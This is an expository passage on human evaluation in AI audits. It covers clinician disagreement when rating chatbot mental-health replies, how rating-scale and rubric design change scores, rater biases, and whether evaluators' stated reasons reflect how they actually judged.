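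Different standards best explain the disagreement over boundaries, but the rubric contributed to it. Its level 4 requires a "clear role statement", and level 2 begins with "No disclaimer", so C may just have read it literally. Level 2 also describes a reply that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and level 4 describes one that recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that contains no disclaimer, diagnoses nothing and suggests seeing a doctor fits half of each description. The psychiatrists had to decide which half mattered more, and presumably did so according to their outlooks. Separate questions about the disclaimer and about overstepping would have made much of this dispute visible before the rating began.

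The case for principled disagreement is weaker on the other factors. The interviews came after the ratings, so the researchers could not use the experts' outlooks to predict the scores, and those outlooks are flexible enough to explain most results. The researchers say A gave the highest scores overall because A put safety first and so passed harmless replies, but the same outlook would also have explained the lowest scores. B, who cared most about engagement, was the strictest of the three on the two harm factors.

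Some patterns look more like ordinary error than principled positions on each factor. B's scores for empathy and for boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, although warmth and disclaimers have little to do with each other. A general impression of each reply probably influenced both scores. Across the psychiatrists, scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, and the researchers conclude that the raters relied on an overall sense of risk.

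Larger groups of clinicians disagree as well. Jafari and colleagues polled over 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). The disagreement among the original three was apparently not unusual. But guessing would also produce an even split, so the poll can't show why psychiatrists disagree. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The experts who rated the outputs agreed 71–77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). This raw percentage cannot be compared with an ICC.

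B suggested that raters may also disagree because they have to imagine who is receiving the reply: "But I might imagine a different person than you do." HealthBench offers some evidence on this. In a separate process, a group had labelled its conversations as clear, lacking information or involving genuine medical uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases where the sole uncertainty was medical, about the same as for clear cases (13.2%).

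This is some evidence against the view that experts disagree mainly because medicine is contested. The psychiatrists might have disagreed less in many cases if the researchers had stated the user's age, history and access to care. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation had other sources.

### Do clinicians agree more when an answer can be checked?

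If different standards cause much of the disagreement, clinicians should agree better on questions with checkable answers than on questions that depend on their standards. The German study by Philipp and colleagues fits this expectation. Five AI systems had to fill a gap in a medical exam question, usually with a single term. Ten physicians rated the answers for correctness without a calibration session, and their kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 across the systems.

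The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, which has no right answer in the same sense. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for difficulty and averaged 0.60 for correctness. Because the physicians and questions were the same, this is a better comparison than one between separate studies, although a three-step scale and a yes-or-no verdict don't offer the same chances to disagree. The reference answers probably also helped physicians agree on correctness. Physicians could decline to judge correctness if they lacked the expertise, and on the hardest questions the typical physician did so about 14% of the time. Removing the judgements people feel least sure of probably raises agreement on the rest.

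Evidence from diabetes care suggests the opposite. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior UK diabetes clinicians and a chatbot to answer the same questions from patients about their glucose readings. Three of the clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers, excluding their own, without being told who had written it.

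The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.27, almost the same as in the psychiatric study. Of the six qualities, clinical accuracy had the lowest ICC (0.087), although it sounds like the easiest to check. Adherence to guidelines was next lowest (0.10), and empathy and actionability were highest (both 0.32).

The ICC was probably higher for empathy than for facts because the answers differed more in empathy, not because clinicians find it easier to judge. An ICC depends on how much the answers differ, and across the six qualities it rises almost exactly in step with the chatbot's lead over the clinicians. The chatbot scored higher on all six, with a lead of 1.06 points for empathy, 0.99 for actionability, 0.56 for accuracy and 0.50 for guidelines.

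The raters mostly agreed that the chatbot's answers were better. When they guessed who had written an answer, they were right 87.5% of the time, so recognising the chatbot's style may have contributed to that agreement. The ICC for overall quality was only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers. For an auditor who wants to know which of a chatbot's answers are bad, the ICC of 0.154 is more relevant than the 0.27.

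Other results don't fit the expectation either. The psychiatrists agreed less about correctness (ICC 0.20) than about active listening (0.30). In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for value judgements, but the need for such judgements explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

One possible explanation for these findings is that a question can be checkable in principle without anyone having checked it. The German physicians compared a short answer with a reference. The diabetes clinicians had no answer key and had to give each answer a single accuracy score. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, and the clinicians had to decide for themselves how much a small mistake should count, which is partly a question of standards.

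The clinicians flagged safety concerns in about 10% of the answers from each source, nearly all of them minor, and left written comments on 23 of these flags. Fifteen comments were about whether the patient's weight qualified them for a GLP-1 drug, used for diabetes and weight loss, under the rules of Britain's National Health Service. Clinicians can check advice against such a rule once the auditor has named it. Otherwise, a clinician trained in another country could reasonably see no problem.

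### When someone writes the rule first

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) is the clearest counter-example to the psychiatrists' poor agreement in Jafari and colleagues' study, where the pooled alpha was 0.147. It examined an equally grave subject, chatbots' responses to suicide risk, and its clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 across 90 simulated conversations. Six clinicians took part, and three rated each conversation.

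The main difference was the rating form. It contained 30 items about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a valid crisis line. The answers determined one of three ratings, "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", for each of five areas. (A fourth option covered conversations without any sign of risk.)

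The rubric even settled the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so clinicians should give the same rating whether they consider the reminder essential or unnecessary.

The high agreement may have other causes. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, Bentley's employer, and they received training and then feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues warn that prolonged calibration can turn ratings into a measure of group conformity. Pooling the five areas also raises the overall alpha, because the clinicians agreed that chatbots almost always noticed a risk but often failed to ask about it.

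Even with the detailed form, the most common disagreement (63 of 229) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric bases each rating on the most severe item, so a single disputed detail can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

Written criteria do not always produce agreement. HealthBench's physicians also applied written criteria, but its overall figures imply a kappa of only about 0.38. Most of these criteria contained evaluative language, so each physician had to decide what counted as, for example, an appropriate referral. No study has compared clinicians' judgements of the same replies with and without a specific rule, so the effect of the rule itself remains uncertain. Still, Bentley's results show that clinicians can apply a common norm to replies about suicide fairly consistently. The people who wrote the rubric chose that norm, so the results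 do not show whether it is right.

### Preserving disagreement or resolving it

Jafari and colleagues want auditors and developers to stop treating disagreement as noise. They recommend that experts declare their clinical outlook before rating, and that researchers keep ratings from different outlooks separate. Researchers should also report reliability for every factor and average ratings only where reliability is adequate. Where experts disagree most, a person should review the case or the system should act more cautiously. For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, the developer could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits that purpose.

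Their objection to averaging is convincing for boundaries. If psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the mean is 3, which the rubric defines as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is mildly over-directive. The actual reply may contain no disclaimer and give no orders, in which case the mean misdescribes it.

Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people judged an AI's answers and agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.64). But one of them was the study's author, and one of the two independent clinicians agreed with the author so closely that the majority verdict followed the author's view.

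Using disagreement to trigger a review is sensible, but a rule that flagged every gap of two points would flag at least 163 of the 360 replies on boundaries alone, because C so often gave a 2 where A gave a 4. Reviewers would soon ignore it. An auditor should first allow for known differences in level or standard, then look for replies that divide the panel unexpectedly. The trigger will also miss cases where all the experts make the same mistake.

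The alternative is *adjudication*, in which raters discuss a disagreement and try to settle it, or another expert decides. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical, arguing that their experts had already calibrated, that adjudication would require somebody to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. B likewise said that there is no equivalent of a blood test for a good response.

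These objections apply more to forced consensus than to discussion. If the psychiatrists record their independent scores first, they can talk afterwards without losing them. They may find that one of them overlooked a crisis number in the last line, or pictured a teenager where a colleague pictured a middle-aged man. They can correct an oversight without changing their philosophy. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work on adjudication that separates resolvable from irresolvable disagreements, and it is difficult to know which kind a disagreement is without talking to the raters.

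Philipp and colleagues asked the tenth physician to rate the answers on which the first two had reached no majority, and this resolved 91.6% of them. With two possible verdicts, a third vote always breaks a tie unless the voter abstains. The figure therefore shows that the method produces labels, but it is almost no evidence of whether the physicians could have persuaded each other.

Discussion can't settle every dispute, and the one between A and C may well persist. An honest report should preserve both views, but an auditor still has to say whether the chatbot meets the requirement, so somebody must decide whether an explicit reminder is compulsory. Neither psychiatrist has to change their mind, just as doctors can follow a hospital protocol they would have written differently. The decision isn't purely clinical. Jafari and colleagues point out that a strict rule could drive away people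 who have no other support, while a lax one could leave users confused about what they are talking to. They add that patients, carers and peer supporters may weigh these risks differently from psychiatrists.

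## How do the scale and the question change the rating?

A rule that a chatbot must remind users it is an AI has to be turned into a form for evaluators to fill in. The wording of the questions, their order and the rating scale can all change the ratings even when the chatbot stays the same.

### Points, labels and direction

Many rating forms descend from the attitude scales that psychologist Rensis Likert devised in the early 1930s, which typically offer five or seven levels of agreement. More points let evaluators express finer differences, but it is unclear whether they improve the ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) cites some studies of human raters in which extra points made ratings more consistent and others in which very fine scales made them less so. Continuous sliders and fixed steps tend to produce different ratings of the same thing, but neither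 format is consistently more reliable.

Adding points to a rating scale soon stops helping, probably because the rounding error becomes small compared with the error in the evaluator's own judgement. Rounding to the nearest step of size *s* adds an error variance of about *s*²/12. On a range of 0 to 100, a five-point scale has steps of 25 units, so rounding adds an error of about 7 units. An 11-point scale adds about 3 units and a 101-point slider 0.3. If the evaluator's judgement is typically off by 10 units, the total error is 12.3 units with the five-point scale, 10.4 with the 11-point scale and 10.0 with the slider, so going beyond 11 points makes almost no difference.

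Five points can also be too many. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, mostly on five-point questions. To get a working scale, they merged answer options on seven of the nine five-point questions, and reduced the ones about violence and genocide to two options. In a working scale, it takes a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neutral" to "agree". When these thresholds of hatefulness are out of order, at least one middle option is never the most likely answer for any comment. Whether a comment calls for genocide is close to a yes-or-no question, and so is whether a chatbot gave a crisis number.

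Evaluators also need to know what each point on a scale means. Müller's slider had words only at its ends, "very poorly" and "very well", so each volunteer had to decide what a 60 meant. Survey researchers such as Jon Krosnick generally advise labelling every point in words. A *behaviourally anchored* scale goes further and describes an example of behaviour for each level. Smith and Kendall, who introduced the method in 1963 for rating nurses, asked one group to write examples of each quality and a second group to match the examples to the qualities. They discarded any example that the second group matched to a different quality. A similar test might have exposed the problem in Jafari and colleagues' scale for boundaries, where a reply could fit half of level 2 and half of level 4.

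The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its labels. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwarz and others in which people answered on a scale from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5, with the same words at the ends. Participants chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative. A 0 at the bottom suggests that a quality is absent, while a −5 suggests that its opposite is present. A scale that starts at 0 is therefore easier to interpret for potential harm, which has no obvious opposite. It is also safer for higher numbers to mean more harm, because readers easily assume that they do, as the misread harm scale in the psychiatric study showed.

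AI models are sensitive to the same choices. Jo and colleagues had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 versions of a scale. They converted all scores to a common range and divided that range into low, middle and high categories. Changing only the format, the number of points or the use of negative numbers moved about a fifth of the texts into a different category. For toxicity, the share was 29% to 40%. An auditor who compares this year's score with last year's should therefore keep the scale the same, or have evaluators rate some outputs on both the old and new scales.

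### Halo, contrast and other rater effects

Psychologists have names for the habits that distort ratings on almost any scale. As discussed earlier, a Rasch model can estimate severity and central tendency (or centrality), but simpler methods can find signs of all these effects.

| Effect | What the evaluator does | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | Scores nearly everything higher or lower than colleagues do | The averages differ although the outputs are the same |
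| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | The scores spread less than colleagues' scores for the same outputs |
| Halo | Lets a general impression influence the scores for separate qualities | The qualities correlate more than the outputs can explain |
| Contrast | Judges an output against the previous one | The same output scores higher after a bad one than after a good one |
| Anchoring | Stays close to an earlier score | Neighbouring scores resemble each other even in a shuffled order |

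Contrast and anchoring push scores in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in a panel's average. The auditor should check for them in each evaluator separately, which requires the form to record the order in which that evaluator saw the outputs.

Halo is the hardest to prove because qualities often do go together. A well-informed reply may also be clearer and more relevant. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tests for halo in AI models that mark school essays. Sunkavalli predicts each score with a many-facet Rasch model, then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a marker often scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, one overall impression probably influenced both scores.

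The simpler method of correlating the raw scores can produce alarming figures. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.979 between GPT-4's scores for different qualities of a text when it gave them together, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Sunkavalli, who used newer models and the stricter method, found no convincing evidence that the AI markers had more halo than trained people. Asking for each quality in a separate request halved the AI markers' halo. People could similarly score every output on one quality before starting on the next. This seems worth trying, although it takes longer and Sunkavalli tested separate scoring only on AI.

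Asking evaluators to check for specific errors can also change their overall ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall quality scores from two groups of people, only one of which also checked each text for a list of errors. That group's overall scores followed the listed errors more closely. An auditor who wants to know what evaluators notice without prompting should therefore ask for the overall score first and lock it before showing the checklist. If the listed errors are exactly what should count, it makes sense to show the checklist first.

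A single overall score also doesn't show why raters gave it. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined human ratings of eight AI systems that generate emotional text. The average number of emojis a system used accounted for 79% of the differences between the systems' average ratings, and each additional emoji was associated with a rating about 0.16 points higher. The smaller models that seemed to beat larger ones had mainly used more emojis. Emojis may suit emotional text, but a buyer who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that the smaller models wrote better.

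### Rating the whole or its parts

Whenever Müller's simulated AI made a mistake, the volunteers rated the whole sequence lower than they had rated its ten images on average.

| | Whole sequence | Average of its ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection (Exp. 1) | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| Hard-to-see miss (Exp. 1) | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| Obvious miss (Exp. 1) | 53.9 | 69.0 |
| False alarm (Exp. 2) | 78.8 | 84.3 |
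| Miss plus false alarm (Exp. 3) | 65.1 | 73.5 |

Müller concludes that "a few bad apples can ruin an entire sequence". If an evaluator gives 95 to seven faultless images and 20 to three images with a miss, the average is 72.5. If the evaluator then gives the whole sequence 54, the three bad images have 55% of the weight in that score, although they are only 30% of the sequence.

This can favour the more dangerous system, even though Müller notes that rating whole sequences at least doesn't make evaluators more lenient. For example, a detector that loses every person for three images out of ten fails in about the same share of images as one that detects two people out of three perfectly and never finds the third. By the averages from Experiment 1, the first would score 55.5 on every sequence, and the second would average (95.0 + 95.0 + 57.8) / 3 = 82.6. Yet the second is more dangerous, because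 it leaves one person undetected throughout. The averages come from different scenes, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large because the volunteers barely distinguished a short lapse from a total failure.

Rating single images avoids this problem and shows where the detector fails, but it requires ten times as many ratings and hides how the errors are distributed. An average of 70 could come from one person missed throughout or from several people missed briefly. Müller also considers shuffling the images, which would be fairer to a detector that processes each image on its own. Evaluators who see the images in order may know that a blue patch is a person only because they watched someone walk behind a bush. Without this knowledge they would probably be more lenient, and Müller considers leniency undesirable where safety is at stake. An auditor can keep the order and still learn about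 both long and brief misses by recording the errors image by image, then reporting the longest lapse for each person as well as the total.

The volunteers also tended to start at the maximum and subtract points for mistakes. Perfect detection therefore scored about 95 whether the AI had found one person or a crowd, with no extra points for finding people who were barely visible. Scores given this way don't distinguish a detector that is faultless on easy scenes from one that is faultless on hard scenes. Müller suggests either setting ordinary performance at zero and letting evaluators go up or down, or using separate scales for strengths and weaknesses. Separate scales may be safer, because negative numbers make people reluctant to use the lower half of a scale. Choosing harder scenes would also help, because the better detector would then make fewer mistakes than the weaker one.

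### Scores or comparisons

Evaluators can choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. This removes the effect of some evaluators scoring more harshly than others. Dana and Emil, whose scores for the same replies differed by 20 points, would make the same choice in every pair. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports, citing a series of earlier studies on search results, that people agree more when they compare documents than when they grade them one at a time.

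The number of pairs grows faster than the number of items, so the 360 replies in the psychiatric study would make 360 × 359 / 2 = 64,620 pairs. Researchers usually compare only a sample. The method in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* needs fewer than seven comparisons per item, or under 2,520 for these replies.

A bigger drawback for safety audits is that comparing two replies doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If both would endanger a suicidal user, one of them still wins. An auditor can partly solve this by asking whether each new reply is better or worse than a reference reply that only just meets the requirement. The result then depends heavily on the choice of reference.

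Superficial features may also influence comparisons more than absolute scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested AI judges with answers that contained distracting features the judges favoured. The distractions reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences between two answers but changed only 9% of absolute scores. This may be because any visible difference can decide between two answers that are about equally good. The figures may not apply to people, and the emoji study shows that a superficial feature can influence people's absolute scores too. But an auditor who uses comparisons should at least check whether raters consistently prefer the longer or more polished reply.

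### Breaking the judgement into yes-or-no criteria

Another approach replaces the scale with a list of specific criteria, each of which an output either meets or does not. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, is used to check whether the reply meets it. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

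To check the grading, physicians also judged whether replies met particular criteria. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing context and 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty. This check covered only 34 criteria that applied to many conversations, so it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of other criteria, each of which physicians wrote for a single conversation.

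Better wording might not reduce disagreement much. The criterion the physicians were applying explained 15.8% of the variance in their verdicts, but only about 4% to 7% of the variance in whether they disagreed. The length of a criterion had no significant effect on disagreement. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reply and criterion. However, all 34 criteria were fairly general, so these results don't rule out larger gains from narrow, factual items like those Bentley used for suicide risk.

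The strongest figures in favour of yes-or-no criteria concern agreement between people and machines. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated evaluator of health advice agreed much better with a panel of six experts when it used a tree of yes-or-no criteria than when it gave an overall score based on general principles (ICC 0.876 versus 0.291). This shows that the criteria helped the machine imitate the experts, but not that they helped the experts agree with each other. Jo and colleagues found that giving their AI models a detailed rubric did not make the scores less sensitive to the choice of scale. However, their rubric asked for a number on every dimension and then an overall number, so it may have added to the problem of using a scale instead of removing it.

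Experts can also disagree about which criteria belong on the list. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians write separate criteria for each of 823 cases in which an AI system drafted medical notes. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted a clinician's criteria only if an AI grader using them scored the best note above the worst in all three attempts. Of the 5,797 sets of criteria, 3,060 passed. Clinicians evidently find it difficult to turn even their own judgements into a list, although the AI grader may have caused some of the failures.

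Even the accepted lists often ranked notes differently. For the later versions of the system, the two clinicians' lists had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.4, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because the system had improved to a median score of about 95%, which left little difference between notes to detect. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the system, but this finding does not favour their method.

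A sum of criteria can also reward the wrong reply. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the criteria are:

- urges the user to call an ambulance (10 points)
- asks how long the pain has lasted (5)
- explains possible causes (5)
- asks about risk factors (5)
- uses clear language (5)

A reply that does everything except mention an ambulance gets 20 of the 30 points, or 67%, while one that clearly tells the user to call an ambulance and then stops gets 50%. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but a minimum count doesn't solve this problem, because a reply could meet 29 and still omit the ambulance. The auditor has to make some criteria compulsory, much as test pilots using the Cooper-Harper decision tree answer questions about basic requirements before finer ones.

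The weights also need justification. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no clear reason for weighting one point above another and did not link the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. Length can distort the total too, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the later HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 cases of clinicians' questions, therefore adjusts its scores for length.

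A checklist's total score can miss errors that nobody anticipated. Shah and colleagues' criteria reward what a note should do but carry no penalties, so a note that invents a diagnosis scores lower only if the clinician included a criterion that rewards avoiding this error. An overall rating can reflect unanticipated errors, and so can a blank box for other errors at the end of the checklist.

### Correcting the system while judging it

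Some audit forms ask evaluators to fix errors as well as report them, for instance by drawing a box around a face that the AI missed. Doing so may change their opinion of the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), 153 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector that was wrong on 18 of them. Those who corrected the errors trusted the detector less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who only marked each result as right or wrong. This held whether the detector improved, got worse or stayed the same. The researchers suggested that people remember errors better after spending time on them.

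But the people who made corrections had also heard that the detector would learn from them, which might have raised their expectations. In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), the same researchers separated the two influences by varying whether people corrected the errors and whether they believed the detector was learning. The belief made no significant difference. The researchers write in the abstract that giving corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their tests on the 107 participants found no significant effect on either, although the result for accuracy was borderline. The only significant effect was that people who made corrections thought the detector had changed more for the worse. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 study, so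 the follow-up is not an independent confirmation.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants also changed the list of words that the program had supposedly relied on. Changing the list had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting an obvious error draws attention to a system's faults, whereas choosing relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways, and none varied subjectivity on its own.

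In the follow-up experiments, both systems were right 80% of the time in every round, yet people's estimates of their accuracy fell during the face-detection task and rose during the text tasks, regardless of what feedback they gave. The researchers had not been looking for this result. When evaluators have already marked each output as right or wrong, an auditor can calculate accuracy from those marks instead of relying on the evaluators' impressions.

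## Can explanations serve as audit evidence?

Auditors cannot tell from a score of 45 why the evaluator gave it, so many audits collect written reasons along with the ratings. Some also show evaluators an explanation of the AI's decision, such as a heat map or a set of similar images, in the hope of exposing a flaw that is not visible from the decision alone. Psychologists have doubted for half a century that people's own reasons show directly how they reached a judgement, although both kinds of explanation can appear to do this.

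### People misreport why they judged as they did

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they made it. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

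In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. They claimed that these traits had made them dislike him, when the reverse was true. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot, and justify a low overall score with faults they noticed only because of a bad first impression.

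Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that measured how accurate such reasons are. Women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of it differed in five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. The stated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.94 for her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. People who never saw the application, and guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgement, were about as accurate as the readers on every rating, so even the accurate explanations did not require insight into one's own mind.

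These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares group averages for only five facts, and a correlation across five data points must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Group averages also can't show whether individual readers knew what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their results could reflect participants' ideas about what the experimenter expected. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

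Their argument is most convincing for what they call the mechanics of judgement, such as the order of the items, contrast with the previous item and anchoring on an earlier number. People don't think of these influences because they seem absurd reasons for liking or disliking something. If people did notice them, they would presumably correct for them, and the effects would disappear. An auditor therefore can't expect evaluators to report contrast or halo effects in a comments box, and has to look for them in the scores.

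### When people do know their reasons

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that most of these experiments had asked participants for information they never had. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to, preferably while it is still in short-term memory. If asked about something they did not attend to, they have to infer an answer. Participants also can't remember why they behaved differently from another experimental group, because they never made that comparison.

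Under better conditions, reports can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then sorted them. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. In an experiment by Schwartz, the reasons people gave fitted their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But in both tasks, people were looking for a rule they could put into words. An evaluator may follow a rule such as "deduct about 30 points for any figure on the tracks" without formulating it.

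More recent evidence also favours some self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with computational models of the choices. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the view that people have little insight into how they decide.

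For an audit, the timing and wording of the question matter a great deal. An evaluator asked "What did you notice in this reply?" straight after rating it may remember the answer, while one asked "What do you generally base your scores on?" after 300 replies is more likely to offer a theory. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies were interviewed at the end, and their accounts seemed to fit harm scores whose scale the researchers had read backwards.

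Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. They attribute this to the formal rules that both professions learn. If so, an evaluator whose reasons match the rubric has shown knowledge of the rubric, but not necessarily that the rubric determined the score.

Omissions from evaluators' explanations are even harder to interpret. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A chatbot's confident tone may have influenced every evaluator even if none of them mentions it.

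### What happens when people have to give reasons

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they justified choosing the wrong face, sometimes by praising a detail that the face they had chosen lacked.

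The researchers call this *choice blindness*. It shows that people can give fluent, specific reasons for judgements they never held. An auditor could use the same method by altering a few of the evaluators' scores and asking them to explain the results, as long as the auditor reveals the change afterwards. If most evaluators defend a 70 that was originally a 40, their reasons are weak evidence of how they arrived at any other score. Similar faces are easy to confuse, though, and someone who has just rejected a reply for omitting a crisis number would probably notice an altered score.

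Giving reasons can also make the judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that a consumer magazine's experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted and rated the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people find reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit them.

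The danger is greatest when evaluators recognise quality but can't describe it, as was the case at first for the neonatal nurses who recognised infections. It should be smaller when a rubric already states what counts. The simplest precaution is to record the score before asking for the reason. Müller's volunteers rated each railway sequence before explaining the rating, but they knew they would have to explain every one, and what they wrote about one sequence may have influenced how they rated the next. Measuring the effect of having to explain would require a comparison group that was never asked for explanations.

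Yet expecting to justify a decision can improve judgement. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on people who expect to answer for their decisions. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the decision was reached. People tend to shift towards the audience's view if they know it, and to look for arguments defending a position they have already committed to.

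An evaluator who reports to the developer's product manager a week before the launch can easily guess which result the manager would prefer. It would be better to tell evaluators at the outset that an independent specialist will question them about some of their ratings, without saying which. This is consistent with the lesson of the jam experiment, because evaluators who expect questions can still record their scores before they write anything.

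### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor can test whether a particular group of evaluators explain their ratings accurately without deciding whether people in general can do so. The auditor varies the features of the cases independently, estimates how much each feature changes the ratings, and compares these estimates with what the evaluators say influenced them.

Suppose Fiona rates 48 railway sequences in which a detector misses someone. The sequences differ in whether the missed person is on the tracks, whether the person is in plain view, and whether the detector misses the person in three images or all ten. Each of the eight combinations occurs six times. Afterwards, Fiona says how many points she took off for each feature.

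| Feature | Average rating with it | Average rating without it | Estimated effect | Fiona's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the tracks | 54 | 78 | −24 | −5 |
| Person in plain view | 61 | 71 | −10 | −10 |
| Missed in all ten images | 65 | 67 | −2 | −20 |

Because the features vary independently, the difference between the averages is a fair estimate of each feature's effect. Each average comes from 24 ratings. If Fiona's ratings of comparable scenes have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the standard error of a difference is 15 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or 4.3 points. Her ratings therefore clearly depend on the tracks. A longer lapse could have no effect, but its effect is very unlikely to be the 20 points she believes.

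Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest a further control, which is to ask someone who has not seen Fiona's ratings to guess her figures, knowing only what the features are. If the guesses are as close to the estimated effects as her own figures are, the auditor learns no more from her explanation than from common sense.

Despite the mismatch, Fiona's figures may still be useful as a description of what she thinks *ought* to count. For a pure detection task, their emphasis on long lapses is more sensible than her actual scoring. The auditor could show her the table and ask which column she agrees with. If she chooses her own figures, a formula can apply them to the recorded errors more faithfully than she did.

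### What the railway volunteers wrote

Müller sorted the volunteers' written reasons into 44 categories, and calculated how often each category occurred. This allows a rough version of the comparison.

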